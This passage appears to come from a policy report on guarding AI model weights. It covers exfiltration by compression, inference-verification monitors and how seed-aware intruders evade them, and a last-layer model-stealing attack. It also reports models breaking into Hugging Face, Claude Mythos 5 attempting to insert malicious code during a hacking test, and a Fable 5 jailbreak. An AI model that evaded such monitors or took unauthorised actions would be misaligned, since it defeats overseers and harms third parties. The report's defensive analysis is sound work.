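| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | 3.22 |

At 14 times compression, the smaller model's MMLU score fell by less than two points. But its loss rose by 0.41, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before, a considerable decline in the one task a base model learns to do.

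The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 11 times compression. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so more training might have recovered much of the loss.

The claim that weights can be compressed about 100 times is based on Llama 3 70B. Brown and colleagues found that they could compress its weights by a factor of 160 and still keep them numerically close to the originals. They did not fully evaluate the compressed model because they lacked the computing resources. Small numerical errors can add up across many layers, so numerical closeness is weak evidence that the model would still be useful.

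The factors of 16 and 100 also overstate how much this file could be compressed, because they start from two bytes per parameter and DeepSeek's base model already stores most of its parameters in one. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which worked fairly well for the small Qwen model, would shrink the file about seven times and cut the copying time from 160 days to 23. Shrinking it 16 times would leave half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the small Qwen model had when it lost eight points.

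A thief would then need enough computing power to retrain the whole model. A billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2, but retraining a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes many more chips than running it. Someone who stole a base checkpoint would have to do post-training anyway and could combine it with this retraining.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. They first trained a model so that its weights were less alike, but this made them only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

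Next they tried changing the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can undo much of this with standard mathematics. In a test on a single layer, the researchers recovered working weights quickly, though relearning every layer at once was much harder.

The third defence was a watermark, a hidden record of when and where a copy of the weights was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. They consider it the most promising of the three defences. But they do not report whether it survives compression or their own method of repairing a compressed model, which used up to a billion tokens. They also did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

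### Checking the answers that leave a server

A developer can also look for data hidden in a model's answers. An intruder who hides data there has to change some of the tokens. The model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can rerun the request on a trusted machine and see which tokens the model should have picked.

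Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built such a check and tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They estimated that it would slow a hidden leak at least 200-fold for one of the largest models. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and the model might be out of date by then. They present the method mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

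The check is harder because tiny rounding differences between chips can also change a token on an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one such mismatch in 41 to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. When they set the earlier check from Rinberg's team to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it went off for every honest stream of responses in their main test and missed the attack entirely. This was partly a test of a rule that Rinberg's team never proposed, because they had not specified how to combine evidence over time.

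The newer method builds up evidence over many responses. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each response j:

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \big(1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)\big)$$

A_j is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ_j sets how strongly the new response counts. The score rises after a suspicious response and falls after a clean one. The researchers keep seven such scores for different degrees of mismatch and raise an alarm when their average reaches 200. This holds the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic stays similar to the honest traffic they used for calibration.

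The method caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor never detected one within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, stealing 1.6 terabytes would take about 420 trillion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as Arcee used to pretrain its largest model. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens. The check could therefore make it impractical to steal weights in bulk through a server's answers, but could still miss the theft of a key that unlocks a stored checkpoint.

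### Fewer copies, shared approval and encryption

Simpler measures probably matter more for a base checkpoint. RAND treats keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other defences, because a developer can't protect copies it doesn't know about. A developer could apply this to training by listing every checkpoint, deleting those it no longer needs, and checking backups for remaining copies.

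Requiring two people to approve access would stop a dishonest employee from opening the file alone. It would also help against an outsider who had taken over one employee's account. But it is slow, and researchers who need the checkpoint every day may press for exceptions.

Encryption protects a stored checkpoint well as long as the key is kept somewhere else. A model in use is harder to protect, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they considered the technology too immature for everyday use.

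Marking a model may help its developer prove where a copy came from, but it does not prevent theft. The developer needs the file to read a watermark in the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, so that the developer could recognise it just by prompting it. This training would have to happen before a base checkpoint is saved, because a mark added to the finished release would not appear in earlier copies.

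### What a public interface gives away

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its weights. However, someone can recover a small part of the weights by sending the model carefully chosen queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Their attack works on the last layer. At each step a model reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get l scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Since l is much larger than h, the scores can vary in only h independent ways:

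$$\text{scores} = W \cdot g(p), \qquad W \text{ has } l \text{ rows and } h \text{ columns}, \quad h \ll l$$

where g(p) is the hidden state for the prompt p. The researchers sent more than h different prompts, reconstructed the scores, and counted how many independent directions they contained. This gave them h, and the same data gave them W multiplied by an unknown matrix. They proved that nobody can work out W exactly this way for the usual design of language model.

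The attack cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the size of the hidden state, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

The last layer is a very small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA, it would hold about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%, based on figures from Carlini and colleagues. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same kind of data can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer below. The bottleneck is a feature of the model's design, and nearly all the weights remain unknown.

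RAND's experts' answers on whether anyone could extract a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The published results are much closer to obviously infeasible. As with distillation, the attack normally reaches only the finished model.

### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two things that someone with stolen weights would need: the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. They might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

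The computing power needed to run a stolen model is a modest obstacle for one user but a large one for a business selling access. A 1.6-terabyte base model would need at least two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, since each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and each server about 1.1 terabytes. Banerjee argues that a country like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to compete with the original developer on price. Spies or weapons researchers who only wanted to use the model themselves would need far fewer chips. Banerjee also expects the most valuable target to be an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

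RAND's short list of what a thief would need to use stolen weights fits a finished model better than a base checkpoint. Someone who stole a base checkpoint would also need the data, computing power and skilled people for post-training. Public tools and other models' answers would supply part of this, but probably not the methods that put the leading developers ahead.

Post-training methods may be easier to steal than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable idea can leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of someone's screen, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent. They add that these methods can greatly improve a model at fairly low cost. A spy who had stolen a base checkpoint would therefore gain a lot by also persuading one member of the post-training team to talk.

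## Rules for guarding weights that have not been released

Developers mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their unreleased weights. California has required the largest developers to publish their security practices since January 2026, and the European Union requires "adequate" protection. But there seems to be no public record of a regulator inspecting the machines where a company keeps its weights.

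Most of the rules apply to "model weights" or "unreleased" weights in general, which on a plain reading includes base and helpful-only checkpoints. Risk assessments are narrower, because companies mostly test and report on models that people use. A developer may therefore guard a base checkpoint well without ever assessing how much its loss would matter.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed standard. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 was that capable, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the security requirement to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts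 at stealing model weights".

"Most attackers" includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. The standard leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This presumably includes the researchers who turn a base checkpoint into an assistant, so the standard does not commit Anthropic to protecting early weights from the people who handle them most.

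On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion, which had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Its reasoning, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the weapons threat depends on many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one.

One weakness in the argument is that a single thief can supply everyone else. LLaMA reached the public through one person with research access. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak within days, but it could not stop stolen weights from spreading once they were shared by torrent.

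The standard brought more than 100 new security measures. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, though in 2025 it called these limits preliminary. Cloud companies that host Anthropic's models have to apply equivalent controls. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

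These controls should cover base and helpful-only checkpoints, since they apply to weights and wherever they are stored. But the level of protection depends on what a model can do. Anthropic announced ASL-3 when it launched Opus 4, whose base checkpoint must already have existed, and it has not explained when in training the stronger protection begins. Less capable models stay at ASL-2, which aims only to stop most opportunistic attackers. It still requires strict rules on copying weights and allows them to be stored only on approved systems.

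Anthropic's explanation for leaving out state attackers has also changed, though both versions may be true. In 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

### What the 2026 revision changed

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept that division in version 3.4, from July 2026:

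| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for scarce experts in designing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
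| Automate the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 does not try to stop the state-backed groups that SL4 covers, so Anthropic recommends a level of security that it has not promised to reach on its own. It argues that a developer that paused to improve its security could fall behind others with weaker protections, which might leave the world less safe. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research and lacks a strong case that the risk is contained.

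In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. One of the people who developed these policies in 2023 defends the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he says their original purpose was to force developers to act urgently on safety. A company that can revise its security goals is under less pressure to act urgently.

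In exchange, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. They have to cover every publicly deployed model, but they have to cover an internal model only if it adds significantly to the risk of misaligned behaviour or automated research, so a base checkpoint in storage would not qualify. The inventory in the February report lists the models Anthropic serves, including internal ones and Claude Gov, and has no category for checkpoints that nobody is running. The same report assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, so a nearly helpful-only model can be examined more closely than the base model it came from.

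Anthropic requires a full external review of a report only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

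*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, finds that nation-state theft was still out of scope that summer. Anthropic acknowledged this and said that no other frontier developer could stop such attackers either. It listed ten controls on weights but blacked out caveats on six, without identifying which. The redactions may keep useful details from thieves, but they also prevent readers from judging which controls to trust.

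The blogger also reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to guard, because new computing suppliers have uneven security and attackers benefit from better models faster than defenders improve. Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation also make theft more attractive by closing off the easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

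Weight security has become a standard part of company policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in the policies of 11 companies, including all four discussed here. Some of the promises are much more specific than others.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, explicitly mentions "unreleased model weights". The company encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It screens employees and contractors and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. Outside assessors test the controls.

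As written, this covers a base checkpoint as well as the next release. But the framework doesn't specify which attackers OpenAI expects to stop, so nobody can compare it directly with ASL-3 or RAND's levels. Its risk assessments apply to models deployed outside the company, but only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI can therefore commit to encrypting a helpful-only checkpoint without having to assess what a thief could do with it.

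OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, comes closer to filling that gap. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI requires security controls for models with dangerous abilities in biology, hacking or AI research, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

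OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026, when it found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical hacking ability. Its models had broken into Hugging Face shortly before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes isolating risky work from the internet so that compromising one system would not be enough to get out. OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

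Most of these changes are meant to stop a model from escaping and causing harm. They may also make theft harder, since weights are harder to copy from an isolated network. But monitoring a model's behavior does not protect an archived base checkpoint, because the checkpoint isn't running.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind sets the level by what a model can do, so a base checkpoint tested before post-training might seem to need less protection than it does.

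Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* has a rule for models that the company considers too dangerous to release. It limits access to a core research team, or to a small number of experts in the most serious cases, and adds protection against hacking and theft. In the most serious cases, this protection extends only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta a lot of discretion. The framework offers much less protection for less dangerous models, presumably because Meta expected to publish many of them.

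### What the law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

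The word "unreleased" makes this one of the few rules that clearly cover base and helpful-only checkpoints. "Internal" parties include employees, so a company's description of its protections must cover them too. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by describing modest protections and maintaining them. On a literal reading, a checkpoint saved before the training run passed 10^26 calculations might also fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

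SB 53 is weaker still on reporting. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service copied a base checkpoint and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it, so the public could remain unaware of such thefts even if every company obeyed the law.

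New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has since opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required them to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Later amendments brought the act close to California's and seem to have adopted its narrower definition. If so, developers will have to report incidents sooner in New York than in California, but may not have to report more thefts.

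Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day. Unlike the other two, it requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits could be the best check so far on unreleased weights if auditors ask for a list of every stored checkpoint and test who can open each one. They would add much less if auditors only confirm that the company has the policies it published.

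The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can comply. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to protect a model throughout the "entire model lifecycle", until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This commitment covers a base checkpoint from the start and, unusually, gives developers a reason to delete old copies.

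The code also requires signatories to state which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders, and to keep a register of the devices and locations where they store weights. The register would help them keep track of copies they might otherwise forget, a problem RAND warned about. The security part of OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same headings as the code, which is some evidence that the code influences what companies promise.

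Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code gives exfiltration of weights as an example. They apparently must report it even if no one has been hurt. For a stolen base checkpoint, this rule is much stronger than California's.

But the code exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense for an old model whose theft would add little risk. It makes less sense for a new base checkpoint, which could score below a public assistant only because it lacks post-training. A thief could do that training, so a developer should compare what the checkpoint could become with what is already public.

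Meta declined to sign the code. It still has to obey the AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that its security is adequate.

### Studying a base model without receiving the file

Researchers cannot download the most capable base models because these belong to closed laboratories. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative to both secrecy and publication. The developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets outsiders use it through an interface, but limits what they may do with it and whether they can modify or copy it. Researchers can then run experiments, and the developer can stop them if something goes wrong.

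OpenAI had already tried this in 2020 with a base model, GPT-3, which it offered through a paid interface while keeping the weights. OpenAI later said it did this to fund its work and because it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights. Rivera and colleagues could include GPT-4's base version in their wargames because OpenAI gave them access, although it has never published the weights.

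Developers can withdraw this kind of access quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw code-davinci-002, the base model behind GPT-3.5. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that around a hundred papers had used the model and that nobody would be able to repeat their experiments. OpenAI then kept it available through its Researcher Access Program, which required an application. This kept some of the work reproducible, but OpenAI decided who could check earlier results.

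*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that existing interfaces often gave researchers too little information about the model and too little access to its internal workings. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that researchers who test safeguards risk losing their accounts, and that companies can show favouritism in choosing who joins their access programmes. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credit for using its models, which helps a student run a small experiment but does not let anyone examine the weights.

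A better interface is technically possible. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, runs large open models on its own computers. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's internal activity and get the results back without downloading the model. A closed developer could offer its base model in the same way, but it would need to limit the number and type of requests, since Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a model from much less detailed information.

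Anthropic exempts trusted organisations from particular filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy, and it continues to monitor them. These exemptions apply to the filters around a finished model and do not give anyone the base version.

Outside testers sometimes get models with more of their safeguards removed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on their own against real targets, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

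Controlled access may prevent a model's weights from being copied, but working with the model can still cause harm. Developers have since tightened their terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new practices for outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the organisations testing Astra.

Anthropic investigated another set of incidents that July. The models involved ran without the usual filters but still had their safety training. They were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses in testing. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic does not say who outside the company, if anyone, may use the helpful-only versions.

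### Whether strict security costs too much

Critics of strict security argue that it slows research and leaves powerful models in the hands of a few companies. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the first complaint. The company said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

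However, most of that cost came from containing models that can hack, not from protecting weights against theft. Anthropic's evidence is more relevant. The company found that requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews. But Anthropic was judging its own programme, and it had not tried to stop states, so stronger security could be considerably more burdensome.

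The burden of these rules also depends on which checkpoint a developer is guarding. Two-person approval mainly affects people still doing post-training. In 2024 Anthropic planned to reduce that burden with research tools that do not give people direct access to the weights. Once post-training is finished, locking up or deleting the early copies should slow down very few people.

The second complaint is that the people who control a strong unreleased model could gain a large power advantage over everyone else, and outsiders would have little chance to examine the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, its top model at the time, and had no plans to release it.

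Weak security would be a poor remedy, because a government that stole a closely guarded model would probably keep it to itself. Strict security can also limit the power of the company's own leaders. Anthropic's recommendation for models that can automate research would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on use, though the company has not promised to follow it unilaterally.

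The critics have a stronger case when they say that security can reduce scrutiny. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now Anthropic guarantees that at least 200 employees can see the complete reports and gives the rest a version with minimal cuts, because some of the information is too sensitive to share widely. The cuts reduce the number of people who can leak the missing details, but also the number who can notice a problem in them. External reviewers see nearly everything when Anthropic commissions a full review, but they are not allowed to publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

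## Rules for weights that are published or already loose

No rule can recall weights that strangers have already copied, but governments can regulate developers before they publish, transfers of weights or access across borders, the companies that store and run models, and the people who use them. The later a rule applies, the more copies it misses. Hardly any rules in force or under discussion treat a base model differently from the assistant built on it.

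### Before publication

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to a small group or through a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a base model, publishing four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. The delay is useful because a developer can't take weights back after publishing them.

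But a hosted trial reveals much more about how people get around an assistant's refusals than about what they could do by retraining the model. Developers often release base versions without such a trial, as DeepSeek did when it posted V4-Pro-Base alongside the finished model.

*Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes tying a model's openness to demonstrated safety. A developer would publish weights only if it had credible evidence that it could control the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the model. The paper finds no standard that developers commonly use for this decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It also points out that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own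 safety framework.

A fair test of the base version would need some cheap instruction tuning and worked examples like those Wang and colleagues used, since anyone who downloads the file can add both. Developers who already test a finished model with its refusals removed would probably learn little more from testing the base version, because that finished model is usually more capable. This would change only if developers found a post-training protection that attackers could not remove.

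Withholding the base version does little to prevent misuse if the developer publishes the finished weights, since people can cheaply remove the refusals. It mainly hurts researchers, who can no longer compare the two versions. If the developer keeps both versions private, it retains control of them, but the safety then comes from publishing neither.

### Why the US review left open models out

In 2026, the US government began reviewing some frontier models before their release. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework, which the White House finished in early August but did not publish. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms. The text states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

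The framework leaves out open models partly because it depends on cooperation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist interviewed by Axios, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's favour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

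MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign responded to officials' suggestions that they might restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety review.

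MacCarthy's best example comes from Meta, an American company. During hacking tests, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test 1.2 less strictly just because anyone will be able to download it. The difficulty of getting Chinese companies to cooperate doesn't explain the exemption here.

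Reviewers could test an open model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with their own open models. This would measure what any holder of the weights could do. It would also answer the common objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards reviewers approved. MacCarthy's reply to that objection is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is weaker because the provider of a closed model can inspect a customer's training data and close the account.

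The framework may not be entirely voluntary for closed models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. It wants the same protections to apply to limits on open-weight models.

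Adam Conner, who wrote that article, pointed out in October that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that submits a finished model must also submit the base version.

Congress may replace this arrangement. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's requirement that developers describe how they protect unreleased weights.

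### The January 2025 export rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the first US rule to restrict exports of model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, companies could not send these weights to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the most trusted group of nations could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

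On a plain reading, the rule covered an unreleased base checkpoint as well as the finished model, if the checkpoint had passed the threshold. For many models, pretraining uses most of the computing power, so the checkpoint and the finished model would often have had the same status.

The rule exempted published weights. This was sensible in one respect, because a licence requirement could not stop people abroad from copying a file already on a public website. But it also meant that a developer who needed a licence to send a model to a foreign customer could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights.

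The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, calling it overly complex and bad for American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule would have added a category for model weights to the government's list of controlled technology. Without that category, officials who wanted to control a particular model had to use other powers.

### The June 2026 directive

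The government used those other powers on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

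The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the flaws minor.

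Anthropic later tested its argument. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models the company tried could write the same exploit code. The eight included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order didn't affect. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government and Amazon could check this fairly specific claim.

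Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

No weights had left Anthropic's machines, so the government was treating the use of a hosted model as an export. US export law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review points out, someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department itself had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests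 many members thought the existing law didn't clearly cover it.

The government could argue that access to a hosted model gives away part of the technology, because customers can distill the model. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempts finished software that someone could laboriously reverse-engineer. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the question may stay open until the government tries similar controls.

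Export law fits weights much better than it fits the use of a model through chat. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights "the actual technology item itself". A control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them, though not ordinary customers of a closed model. Those employees could include the people who turn a base checkpoint into an assistant. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

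The directive would also be a strange precedent for open models. If one narrow way around the safeguards were reason enough to withdraw a hosted model, no open-weight model could meet that standard, since anyone can remove its refusals completely. Yet the government acted against a model that its provider could monitor, repair and switch off, and two months later it left open models out of its review.

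### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". In general, a chokepoint is a place where people depend on something a government can control, such as a shipment or a company's permission.

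Governments have the clearest opportunity to control weights before they are published. They can require a closed laboratory to get a licence before it sends its base model to a foreign data centre. Export law could also give prosecutors an extra charge against an employee who carried the weights abroad, but it would probably not deter a foreign intelligence service.

A government that wanted to control published weights would have to make developers check who downloads them. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that such checks would destroy the main advantage of open release and probably harm American innovation while doing little to reduce foreign risks. Export controls also do little to prevent misuse within the United States, since an American criminal would not need to export the weights.

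Regulating chips is more promising, at least for models too large to run on an ordinary computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) discusses FlexHEG, a proposed design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules on how the chip is used. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would start by having such chips record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and check in regularly with an authority.

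This could make it harder to use a stolen base model secretly, because the thief would have to find chips without such controls. But Gomes expects existing chips to stay in use long after new ones have the controls, so chips without them would be easy to find for years. Smuggling is also already common. American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months. Removing a model's refusals also takes so little computing power that it could easily fall below the threshold for recording.

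### Repositories, hosts and buyers

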